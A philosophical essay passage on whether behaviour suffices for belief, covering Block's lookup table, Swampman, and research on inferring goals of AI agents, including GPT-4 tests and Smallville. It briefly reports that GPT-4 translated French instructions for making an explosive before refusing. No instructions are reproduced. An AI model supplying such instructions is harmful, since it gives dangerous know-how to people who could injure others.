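They differ more over exact ties, like the one between the bubble and the ordinary interpretation. Dennett regarded radically different interpretations of the same person as important in theory but "practically negligible" for human beings. He cited John McCarthy's comparison to code-breaking, in which a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. But the bubble interpretation is related to the ordinary one, because we construct it from the ordinary one by a rule, and we can apply that rule to a message of any length.

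## The puppet and the lookup table: the right behaviour without a mind

Lewis and Dennett asked which beliefs and desires a person has, and assumed that he has some. But a machine might behave exactly as a person would in every possible situation and still seem to have no thoughts. If it has none, attributing a person's beliefs and desires to it would fit its behaviour perfectly but would be wrong, because it would have no beliefs or desires.

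### A reply for every conversation

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes such a machine. A judge types remarks to it for an hour, and it types replies. Its programmers have already listed every hour-long typed conversation in which one side always answers sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and so on. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

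The list can also take the form of a branching tree, with one reply to each remark the judge could make. If he had only three possible remarks at each turn, and four turns, the programmers would need 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 replies. For real English, Block assumes the following:

- There are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, as the psychologist George Miller estimated.
- About 10¹⁵ of them make sense. Block says this figure is arbitrary.
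- An hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences.

This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, though many would not be sensible conversations. The tree is smaller because it branches only at the judge's fifty remarks. It still needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Suppose the judge asks about Aunt Bertha's garden, and the machine replies that slugs have eaten her lettuces. If he had asked about her wedding instead, it would have given an equally sensible reply, because that reply is on the list too. We could tell from what the woman with the umbrella would have done in other circumstances that she was not carrying it to look respectable, but we cannot use the same kind of evidence to distinguish this machine from Aunt Bertha.

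Block nevertheless thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is good at chess. The machine would be just as stupid if its list had arisen by cosmic accident, because all it does is look things up.

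The same method could control a whole body. An eye that registered only a hundred dots, each black or white, could receive 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, or about 10³⁰. That number is finite, so programmers could in principle list a response to every possible sequence of pictures. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, imagine a table that lists what a man called Jones would do in response to every stimulus his body could receive over 150 years. A creature with this table on a chip in its head, which philosophers call *Blockhead*, would behave as Jones would, whatever happened to it.

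### A body run from Mars

In Christopher Peacocke's 1983 version, a human body has no brain. A computer on Mars receives signals from the body's senses and controls its muscles by radio. Martians have given the computer a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do for any history and present stimulus. Peacocke concluded that the body has no beliefs or desires and is only a Martian marionette.

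The distance to Mars can't be what matters. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes surgeons who move your brain to a vat and connect it to your body by radio. You would presumably still have your beliefs, although your skull was empty. What we say about a remote-controlled body depends on what is controlling it:

| What controls the body by radio | Who seems to be thinking |
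|---|---|
| The body's own brain, in a vat | The person whose brain it is |
| Martians who watch a screen and choose each movement | The Martians |
| A computer that looks up each movement in a table | Nobody, according to Peacocke |

Blockhead carries its table in its own head, so we can't dismiss it as somebody else's puppet. Together, the cases suggest this argument:

1. A system that works by lookup could have all the behavioural dispositions of a person with beliefs and desires.
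2. It would have no beliefs or desires.
3. If having the right dispositions were enough for having beliefs and desires, it would have them.
4. Therefore, having the right dispositions is not enough.

This is a problem for anyone who says that Karl's beliefs and desires are simply those that rationalise his dispositions given his evidence. On this view, if Karl's Blockhead twin receives evidence at all, it must have the same beliefs and desires as Karl. Lewis can resist this conclusion because he took beliefs to be inner causes of behaviour.

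*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processing. This has some appeal if the machine can only type. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say that a similar system doesn't even understand the word "book", because it can respond to the word but not to a book. But Blockhead could fetch the book and read from it, so the reply would have to find a fault in the behaviour of a creature that does everything Jones would do.

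### Accepting the machine as a believer

We could also say that Blockhead does have beliefs. Slors (2015), in *Interpretivism and the Meaning of Mental State Ascriptions*, holds that to ascribe a belief is to say what someone would do in various circumstances. If John believes that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands, he will say "Amsterdam" when somebody asks him for the capital, and will point to it on a map. Slors thinks that ascribing this belief doesn't commit us to any view about the inner causes of John's behaviour. John's Blockhead twin would behave in the same way, so on this view it seems to share his belief.

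Pelczar accepts this conclusion, at least for beliefs, desires and intelligence; he treats conscious experience separately. His Blockhead runs on a workbook of spreadsheets. Each sheet lists the possible states of the body's senses, what the body should do in response to each, and which sheet to open next. Changing sheets lets Blockhead respond differently to the same stimulus at different times, as though it had learned, which it could not do with a single sheet.

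He argues that our beliefs are whatever features are mainly responsible for the behaviour we normally take as evidence of belief. He says these features are the ways our brains' outputs depend on their inputs, and that Blockhead's workbook has the same features. He also argues from evolution. Natural selection shaped our brains for thinking, but the wiring between input and output affected our ancestors' behaviour only through the responses it produced. He concludes that thinking consists in having the right pattern of responses.

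Neither argument seems decisive. Natural selection gave animals fur because it keeps them warm, but a blanket that keeps an animal equally warm is not fur. Pelczar needs thinking to be like keeping warm, which many things can do, rather than like having fur. His opponents deny this, and he recognises that they can claim thinking depends partly on how the brain produces its responses. He replies that they have given no good reason to believe it.

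### Thoughts that lead to other thoughts

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson do offer a reason, which is that beliefs have to cause other beliefs. When someone believes that it is raining and comes to believe that the match is off if it rains, the two beliefs tend to make him believe that the match is off. Blockhead's past affects only which part of the table is in use. It played no role in producing the contents of that part, which were already there.

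Pelczar replies that Blockhead's later dispositions do depend on its earlier states. This is true, because what has happened so far determines which sheet is open. But when Karl hears that the baker has moved to Mill Street, he enters a lasting state that will take him there when he wants bread, make him redirect a stranger, and lead him to conclude that the old shop is empty. When his Blockhead twin hears the same news, it opens a new sheet. That sheet and the ones that may follow it contain separate entries for buying bread, for strangers and for questions about the old shop. Nothing in the workbook corresponds to the single piece of information that Karl uses on all three occasions.

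This is a good reason to think that Blockhead lacks beliefs, as long as we don't set the requirements for belief too high. If we required a separate inner state for every belief, we might exclude creatures whose brains stored information in a more scattered way. Williams has given up that requirement. Block also warns against concluding that Martians can't think because their psychology works differently from ours. He needs to claim only that *some* ways of producing behaviour don't count as thinking, and he admits that he can't say exactly what "richness" of processing a thinker needs.

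Lewis's appeal to what a state typically does in a population gives no beliefs to a single Blockhead living among human beings, because it is in none of the brain states that are beliefs in us. But the appeal doesn't settle the case of a planet of Blockheads, all with copies of the same workbook. There, having a particular sheet open would typically result from certain experiences and lead to certain actions. To decide whether this made it a state of belief, we would still have to know whether beliefs must also interact with one another as Karl's do.

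### Machines of realistic size

No one could build Block's machine, so we might limit the theory to systems that could exist. Block replies that behaviourists were trying to say what intelligence *is*, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He adds that if matter were infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, the whole list might fit inside a head.

Limiting the theory in this way would be reasonable if we only wanted to know when behaviour is good *evidence* of a mind. Real systems can't store 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, so we can be confident that someone who converses sensibly for an hour isn't using Block's list. But then we are treating the behaviour as evidence that something more complicated is going on inside. If that is why the behaviour impresses us, it is odd to say that the behaviour alone makes it true that the person has beliefs.

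Dennett suggested to Block that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly without an explosion in the amount of searching it has to do. Block answers that Dennett thereby concedes his main point, because the condition concerns how the system works. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of the lookup machine may pass. But if the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings may fail, since our brains may cope only because our problems are short.

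Block suggests other machines that would avoid the combinatorial explosion. One would calculate the paths of all the particles in your body, solving the same equations again and again, and move a robot's fingers as yours would have moved. He thinks this machine would not be doing philosophy when it imitated you doing philosophy, but admits he hasn't fully argued for this. Its case is much less clear than the lookup table's, because if the machine represents all your neurons and how they affect one another, something in it corresponds to the way your thoughts lead to other thoughts.

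Someone might object instead that the machine works only because the conversation has a fixed length. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. We could say that people *would* go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never became bored or died. But that claim distinguishes people's memory from their motivation and their understanding of language, so it is no longer only about behaviour.

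### What an ideal interpreter may know

On the interpretivism that Byrne discusses, people believe whatever an ideal interpreter would say they do. Whether Blockhead is a counterexample depends on what she is allowed to know. Nobody may tell her at the start what her subject believes or wants, since the thesis would then be trivial. Byrne finds two different interpreters in the literature:

- Dennett's uses our everyday methods, but with perfect concentration and no mistakes about the physical facts. She has to see her subject, perhaps through hidden cameras, and may notice sweating, blinking or reddening ears.
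- Davidson's works more like a scientist, from records of which sounds someone makes in which circumstances. She could do this in a laboratory without ever seeing him.

Neither is supposed to need to look inside anyone's head. But Byrne thinks we could tell the interpreter about inner facts if they matter. If Peacocke is right about the puppet, we can tell the interpreter that its body is hollow.

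We have to be careful how we tell her, however. If we say that evil Martians are controlling the body, we are giving her facts about the Martians' minds. If she has to work out for herself whether the Martians can think, she must first make sure that they aren't puppets controlled from Venus, and then that the Venusians aren't puppets controlled from Pluto. Byrne avoids this regress by leaving the Martians out. We could shrink the computer and put it in the body's skull, and he doubts that this would change our view of whether the body had a mind. The interpreter therefore needs to know only how the computer works. (Byrne himself finds Peacocke's verdict debatable.)

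This protects the thesis from the puppet counterexample, but it makes the interpreter's role unclear. If we can state a rule, such as that nothing that looks up all its responses in a table has beliefs, we can apply it to the facts ourselves and don't need her. If we can't state a rule, we have to trust her judgement about unfamiliar machines, and human judgement isn't very reliable here. Block mentions Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

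We could also bar the interpreter, on principle, from looking inside the head. Jackman (2017), in *Interpretivism and "Canonical" Ascriptions*, discusses a version by Bruno Mölder that lets the interpreter use someone's other mental states, behaviour, surroundings and personal background, including history and dispositions. Jackman points out that brain scans are not on the list, and that leaving them out is part of what makes this a theory of interpretation. On Mölder's version, Blockhead's workbook would not count against it, but its history might, since it was built only last week.

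Mölder doesn't require the interpreter to be ideal. He worries that if only an ideal interpreter could make correct attributions, ordinary people would always be wrong about one another. Jackman answers that an ordinary attribution is correct if an ideal interpreter would make it too, even if we make it on poorer grounds. But he doubts that an ideal interpreter would always arrive at a single attribution, because there may be no precise rules for which interpretation is the most coherent.

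Byrne's other objections apply even if the interpreter can look inside her subject's head. Suppose that, by a law of nature, anyone with certain beliefs emits rays that confuse any interpreter nearby. The interpreter would then get her subject's beliefs wrong. She couldn't avoid this by considering what he would believe if he emitted no rays, because he would then no longer have those beliefs. Or suppose that someone with extraordinary eyesight correctly believes that nobody is watching him. If an interpreter started watching, he would notice and give up the belief.

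We could weaken the thesis so that the interpreter may miss some beliefs but never attributes one wrongly. Byrne replies that someone who reaches for a cup may think it is an illusion and be pretending to be fooled. To rule this out, the interpreter would need to know what that person would do in many other situations, and, as with the rabbit in the grass, no real interpreter knows that much.

### Minds that show nothing

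A mind might also lack the usual behaviour. In the 1960s, Putnam imagined *super-spartans*, who suppress every wince and groan because they think it shameful to show pain. Their descendants, the *super-super-spartans*, still feel pain and dislike it, but won't even admit that they know what pain is. Block takes the case to show that being in pain doesn't require any disposition to behave as if in pain. Similarly, a community of perfect pretenders who never felt pain would show that such a disposition isn't sufficient for being in pain.

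A theory of belief and desire can accept much of this, since pain is neither a belief nor a desire. But the super-super-spartans presumably also *want* their pain to stop. Suppose one of them could stop it by pressing a button in her pocket, with no risk that anybody would find out. If she would press it, that disposition reveals what she wants, and an interpretation that includes both the pain and the shame makes sense of everything she does. If she wouldn't press it under any circumstances, she may still be in pain, but it is less clear that she wants it to end.

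Lewis could not treat these people like the paralysed Karl, whose state typically makes other people run, because everybody in their community hides pain. He would have to count them among human beings in general, or rely on how their pain affects their thoughts.

Block suggests that a behaviourist could talk about *capacities* instead of dispositions. Someone's dispositions are what she would do in response to various stimuli. Her capacities also include what she would do if conditions inside her were different, for example if her muscles worked or she no longer wanted to hide her pain. By this standard, paralysed people and super-super-spartans both have the capacity to show what they feel.

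Galen Strawson's *weather watchers*, from *Mental Reality* (1994), are intelligent creatures who spend their lives rooted to the ground, taking a deep interest in the weather. They have beliefs about it and hope for sun or rain, but they have no body parts to act with and no disposition to do anything. Even if they would wave once we gave them arms and the nerves to move them, that doesn't mean they are disposed to wave now. As Block points out, a man doesn't have the capacity to bear children merely because surgeons might have given him a womb.

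If weather watchers are possible, an interpreter cannot find out what they want by rationalising their actions, because they don't act. A watcher who feels rain ought to believe that it is raining, so charity still gives the interpreter a reason to attribute that belief. But the evidence doesn't show whether the watcher is pleased. Two watchers might receive exactly the same evidence, one hoping that the rain will last and the other that it will stop, and no behaviour would distinguish them.

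A critic could say that we find weather watchers easy to imagine only because we imagine ourselves unable to move. Our own thoughts of rain might be about rain partly because we have spent our lives sheltering from it. The critic then has to explain how a watcher differs from a barometer, which also responds to the weather. If he says that the watcher feels the rain, or that its thoughts lead to other thoughts, he concedes that something other than behaviour helps make a creature a thinker.

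### Swampman

In 1987, Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, *Swampman*, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends by name, moves into his house and appears to write articles about radical interpretation.

Unlike Blockhead, Swampman has the same inner processes as a person. His states change one another just as Davidson's did, and he lacks only a past. Davidson thought that lacking a past was enough to leave Swampman without thoughts. Swampman can't *recognise* Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and he didn't learn the word "house" from contact with houses, so Davidson concluded that Swampman means nothing by the sounds he makes.

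The point about the friends is convincing. Nobody can remember someone they have never met, so Swampman's apparent memories of a colleague are not real memories, and may not even be thoughts about that colleague. But it doesn't follow that he has no thoughts when he looks at a cup of coffee, reaches for it and finds it too hot.

Davidson's own method seems to count against him here. If Kurt's interpreter followed Swampman around for a month, she would find that he holds "It is raining" true when it rains near him, and that he reasons and acts accordingly. She would have as much evidence as she would have had from a month with Davidson. To deny that Swampman means anything, Davidson has to rely entirely on what happened before she arrived.

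Other accounts disagree about how much Swampman's past matters:

- For Lewis, Swampman is in physical states that typically play the role of belief in human beings, so he can have beliefs if he counts as one of us. Charity is harder to apply, because it asks what he ought to believe given the life he has led, and he hasn't led one.
- For Williams, who explains perception by evolved functions, Swampman perceives nothing, like the chance duplicate of Sally.
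- If Dennett is right about the vending machine, Swampman's states could gradually come to be about the things around him as he deals with them.

Swampman is therefore a counterexample only to versions of interpretationism that make belief depend on present dispositions alone, and only if he has no beliefs. Lewis included Karl's whole history among the physical facts, and Mölder also lets an interpreter use a person's history, so either could treat Swampman and Davidson differently. But neither has to say that Swampman has no beliefs, since a past can help to settle what someone's thoughts are about without being necessary for having thoughts.

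## Inferring the intentions of artificial agents

Engineers can test a robot far more thoroughly than an interpreter could test Karl. They can run the same program in the same room a thousand times, change one thing, and record what the robot does differently. Unlike Swampman, the robot also has a history that they can look up. Even with all this evidence, computer scientists trying to work out a robot's goals have run into some of the same problems that philosophers found with people.

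### Rewards and planners

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. It produces a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, much as a utility function does. Researchers usually assume that the agent chooses the best actions, perhaps with some random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked what we can learn from behaviour without knowing how rational the agent is (*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, 2017). They were writing about machines that learn what people want, but their result applies to any agent.

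An agent's *policy* is its complete behaviour. It specifies an action for every situation, including what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. A *planner* is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes the agent's biases as well as its rationality. A planner p and a reward function R fit a policy π if p(R) = π.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can only charge or clean. It charges when its battery is low and cleans when its battery is full. Here are four interpretations:

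| | Reward with low battery: charge / clean | Reward with full battery: charge / clean | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.9 | Choose the higher reward |
| Reversed | −0.8 / −0.1 | −0.2 / −0.9 | Choose the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Charge if low, clean if full |
| Always right | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Choose the higher reward |

All four interpretations fit everything the robot does. On the reversed interpretation, it dislikes charging most when its battery is low, and it charges then because it always does what it likes least. (Unlike the inverted vole, which acted sensibly on absurd beliefs, this robot has no absurd beliefs but is perfectly irrational.) We can make any reward function fit any policy by choosing a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. We therefore can't infer anything about the robot's rewards from its behaviour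 unless we assume something about its planner.

Researchers already knew of two milder problems. The scale of the rewards is arbitrary, but this is harmless, as it is for utility. Different reward functions can also make the same actions optimal in one environment, but we can tell them apart by watching an agent that acts optimally in enough other environments. This doesn't work when we don't know how rational the agent is, because the reversed interpretation will fit the robot's behaviour as well as the sensible one in every environment.

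Choosing the simplest interpretation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an interpretation, and argue as follows:

1. If we have a program for any planner and reward function that fit the policy, we can turn it into a program for the policy with a short addition that applies the one to the other.
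2. If we have a program for the policy, we can turn it into a program for the indifferent or the always-right interpretation with another short addition.
3. These two interpretations are therefore never much longer than the shortest one that fits.
4. We can reverse any interpretation by adding two minus signs, so the reversed interpretation is about as short as the sensible one.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible interpretation is written as a single character. The argument therefore requires a reasonable language, in which simple operations such as adding a minus sign take little code.

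Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible interpretation of a human being is much longer than the silly ones, because it has to describe our biases in detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The problem doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the sensible interpretation were very short, the reversed one would be nearly as short.

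To choose between these interpretations, we need *normative assumptions* (the paper's term) about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, we could assume that the robot gets what it wants more often than not. This rules out the reversed interpretation but not the one on which the robot is always right. On that interpretation, if the robot drives under the sofa and gets stuck, it wanted to be stuck there. We could instead list some likely biases in advance, such as short-sighted planning, and infer preferences and biases together. Owain Evans and his colleagues have done this, but the method depends on listing the right biases.

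Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions of this kind, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Lewis's principle of Charity is one such assumption.

### What an action is for

We may not need an agent's whole reward function to know why it did something. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether an agent intends an outcome. Roughly, it does if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome.

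In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays £50,000, the garage is worth £20,000, and Bob doesn't care about the car. In thousands of pounds, his options are worth:

| | Set fire | Don't set fire |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 30 | 0 |
| The insurer will pay whatever he does | 30 | 50 |
| Alice's car will burn whatever he does | 30 | 0 |

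Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. But he would still start it if the car were going to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that he will.

The formal definition uses a *causal model*, which specifies how each variable depends on others. Let π be the agent's policy and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

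expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it

and no smaller set of outcomes would make this true. We need sets because people can have several reasons for acting. Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and keep her money if she could get only one of these benefits. We need the smallest set because otherwise Alice's car would count as part of Bob's aim. If we fix both the payment and the loss of the car, not starting the fire is again worth 50, but fixing the payment alone is enough.

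This definition is *subjective*, because we calculate the expected utilities from the agent's own beliefs about what causes what. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was.

We usually can't inspect an artificial agent's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention, which doesn't require us to know the agent's utilities. We fix an outcome in the real environment, let the agent adapt, and see whether it changes its policy. If it does, and fixing only part of the outcome would not have changed the policy, the agent intended that outcome.

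The two definitions coincide under two conditions. First, the agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it maximises expected utility however we change the environment. Second, it must prefer its policy to the alternative only when the policy has strictly higher utility. To see why the second condition matters, suppose an app gets a utility of 1 whenever a user watches a video. All users watch addictive videos but only half watch comedies, so showing addictive videos has an expected utility of 1 and showing comedies has 0.5. If all users were certain to watch either kind, both policies would have an expected utility of 1. The app shows addictive videos in order to make people watch, according to the subjective definition. But if it would still show them when the policies tie, its behaviour doesn't change, so the behavioural test doesn't detect the intention.

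We can use the behavioural test to identify an intention even when we can't use it to identify the beliefs behind it. The woman with the umbrella would leave it at home if she were certain to stay dry without it. This is true whether she expects rain or thinks it unlikely but dreads it. So we can say she takes the umbrella to stay dry even if we don't know how likely she thinks rain is.

However, robust optimality is a strong assumption about the agent's planner. A reversed Bob, who hates money and always does what he likes least, would respond to every test just as Bob would. If we do make the assumption, we can infer quite a lot. According to Ward and colleagues, Jon Richens and Tom Everitt showed that a robustly optimal agent's behaviour reveals the correct causal model of its environment.

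The test also gives useful results for agents that are far from optimal. CoinRun is a video game in which the player has to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers trained one agent on levels like this and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for what it did. They also trained another agent with coins in many different places, and it stopped heading for the end when they put the coin in front of it. On ordinary levels, nobody could have told the two agents' aims apart by where they went.

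### Accidents and intended collisions

If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, investigators may want to know whether it was trying to. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose to compare the car's driving with the most and least dangerous driving possible. At each moment, they calculate three probabilities of a collision: P(max) for the most dangerous policy, P(min) for the safest, and P(car) for the car's own policy. Then they define two quantities:

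scope of agency = P(max) − P(min)

intention-quotient = (P(car) − P(min)) / (P(max) − P(min))

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7. The scope of agency is 0.8, so the car could make a large difference, and the intention-quotient is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A second later, when it is almost too late to stop, the probabilities might be 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95. The intention-quotient is now 1, but the scope is only 0.05. To get a quotient for the whole episode, the method weights each moment by its scope, so moments when the car could hardly affect the outcome count for little. This gives (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 1) / 0.85, or about 0.76.

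In the simulated case, a pedestrian steps onto a crossing on a slippery road, and a parked truck blocks the car's view. The model has about 120,000 states. The method compares the car only with policies that keep moving when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since it would be unfair to blame a car for moving at all. It reaches a verdict only if the average scope is at least 0.5. A quotient of at least 0.75 is then evidence that the car intended the collision, and a quotient of at most 0.25 is evidence that it did not.

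The collision itself gave a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of only 0.18, so there was no verdict. The program then generated similar scenarios by changing how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. After 21 scenarios, including the original, the average scope had reached 0.50 and the quotient 0.84. Cano Córdoba and colleagues then compared this car with two others:

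| | First car | Second car | Third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios examined | 21 | 100 | 26 |
| Intention-quotient | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Scope of agency | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Verdict | Evidence of intention | Not enough evidence | Evidence against intention |

The cars were hard to tell apart in the original collision, but even one scenario with a larger scope could separate them. This illustrates why an interpreter needs counterfactual facts. But the second car's result depends on where we set the thresholds, because its quotient settled at about 0.53 and more scenarios would probably not have changed it.

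A high quotient also doesn't show whether a car is aiming at a collision or only risking one as a side effect. Suppose a delivery car is late and drives as fast as it can, which happens to be the most dangerous way to drive. Its quotient would be 1. But it would slow down if its parcel were certain to arrive on time, and it would drive just as fast if a collision were certain anyway. By Ward and colleagues' test, it intends to arrive on time but does not intend to hit anyone. The quotient seems closer to a measure of recklessness, which investigators may also want to know about.

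The method doesn't take the car's beliefs into account either. A car that mistook the pedestrian for a shadow could get the same score as one that recognised her. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and claim only that their method provides incomplete evidence of intention.

### What would have happened without the agent

In these methods we already know which agent we are investigating. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, also ask how we could tell from data that an agent has been at work. In their example, the weather and a heater both affect the temperature of a room, but neither affects the other. Suppose we find that the heater was on whenever it was cold outside and off when it was warm. Our causal model can't explain this pattern, so if we are confident in the model, we can conclude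 that somebody has been controlling the heater.

To represent this person, they make two copies of the causal model with the same background conditions. One copy describes what would have happened if nobody had intervened, and the other describes what did happen. The agent links the two copies by setting the actual heater according to what the temperature would have been without her. They call the combined model a *structural final model*. We can use the same copy of the undisturbed system to study agents with different aims.

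They assume that the agent knows how the system works and acts quickly enough that conditions don't change before her action takes effect. They don't assume that she is rational, so in principle they could discover that somebody smokes in order to damage his lungs.

To find out which effect an agent is aiming at, Compagno and Zennaro propose changing the effects one at a time. Smoking, for example, gives people pleasure and leaves tar in their lungs. In a simulation, the agent smoked as much as before when they removed the tar, but its behaviour changed when they removed the pleasure. We calculate from their equations that it went from smoking about 60 per cent of the time to never smoking. The agent was therefore responding to the pleasure and not to the tar.

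This test resembles the behavioural test for intention, but we learn less from it about what the agent wants. The simulated smoker smokes when he would have had plenty of pleasure anyway. Someone who smoked to make up for a lack of pleasure would do the opposite and smoke more when the experimenters removed the pleasure. This test would pick out pleasure in both cases, because it shows only which effect an agent responds to.

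The heater simulation has a similar oddity. Without the agent, the heater would come on at random. The agent's rule is to turn it on if the room would otherwise be cold and off if the room would otherwise be warm. So on a cold day when the heater would have come on by itself, she turns it off and the room is cold. This happens a quarter of the time. The method still detects her, because the heater is on for half of the cold days and none of the warm ones.

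If a person always set the heater exactly as it would have been without her, she couldn't be detected from any data. The method also can't tell a person from a thermostat, because both would produce the same pattern. Dennett might accept this, since he was willing to credit thermostats with a few beliefs, but anyone who wants to detect minds needs more than this.

### Changing the prompt

Ward and colleagues also applied their behavioural test to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user writes that he may be having a heart attack and asks whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. If he adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him medical help.

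In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When he asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If he suggested a banana, it agreed. If he suggested an apple, it kept hinting. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and it led him to say "monkey" first. So it seemed to intend him to say "monkey" as a means to getting him to say "banana", which it also seemed to intend.

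In a stranger result, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have realised what the instructions were for until the user's remark made it clear, or it may have known all along, and the remark made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful.

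On both explanations, the remark did more than set an outcome. In CoinRun, the experimenters could move the coin without changing what the agent wanted. But experimenters testing a language model change the outcome by changing the prompt, which also supplies the model's evidence and often its instructions. If the model's answer changes, we don't know whether the outcome, the evidence or the instructions caused it.

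A more general objection to interpreting language models is that if a model's answers depend on irrelevant details of wording, there may be no beliefs and desires that make sense of all its answers.

How serious this is depends on the pattern. Suppose we ask a model in ten different ways whether a shop closes at six, and it says yes seven times. There are several possibilities:

- It says yes whenever the question suggests that answer. We might then interpret it as wanting to agree with the user, and as having no settled belief about the shop.
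- It says yes in English and no in French. Perhaps it has two separate bodies of information, like the driver who never put together what she knew about dinner and the road.
- Its answers follow no pattern. We could say that it is unsure, but only if it also acts as an unsure agent would, for example by checking the time before sending someone there.

Only the last of these really threatens the interpretation, and only if the model doesn't act as if it were unsure. Even then, we could treat a few odd answers as noise, as Jones and Brown did with Ella. The objection may therefore apply only to some models, and it is strongest against those whose answers vary a lot for no apparent reason.

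The tests of GPT-4 don't settle how consistent it is, because they are demonstrations with individual conversations. Ward and colleagues note that a model's response can depend on the prompt in subtle ways, and they assume that the model has changed its policy if the meaning of its answer changes. The banana test is more convincing than the ambulance test because the remark about an apple serves as a control, showing that GPT-4 doesn't stop hinting just because the user suggests a fruit. A similar control for the ambulance test would be an irrelevant remark of the same length, and the experimenters would need to repeat both remarks in many wordings.

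### Agents that keep a diary

A program built around a language model may be easier to interpret than the model alone. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss *language agents*, which store their observations, plans and goals as English sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a short biography. The program records what the inhabitant observes and uses the language model GPT-3.5 to select important memories, draw conclusions from them, and then plan the inhabitant's day.

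One inhabitant had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited everybody in town, asked what they would like to do at the party, and included their suggestions in her plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it would be very hard to explain these conversations without attributing that goal to her. They conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on any viable interpretationist theory, and on Stalnaker's theory. They rely only on the claim that an agent has beliefs if we can suitably interpret it as having them, not on the stronger claim that this is what having beliefs consists in.

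A philosopher who thinks that beliefs are sentences in the head could agree that language agents have beliefs, because these agents have sentences stored in their files, and the sentences affect what they do. Eric Schwitzgebel, however, holds that belief partly involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, so on his view an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer. Someone who defined belief by the way human brains work might deny that language agents have any.

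The stored sentences also help with the lookup-table worry. If an inhabitant of Smallville stores the sentence that the party starts at five, the program can use it when she invites a neighbour, buys food and decides when to go home, whereas Blockhead had no single piece of information that it used on different occasions. We can test this by changing "five" to "six" in her file and seeing whether she does all three differently.

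The party is good evidence that we should attribute some goal to her, but more than one goal might fit. She may want a successful party, or she may want to do whatever her biography mentions. We could find out by cancelling the party and seeing whether she is satisfied once she has followed the instructions. One could also say that the goal belongs to a character in a story that the language model is only continuing. An interpretationist might reply that this doesn't matter, as long as the whole program behaves as an agent with that goal would.

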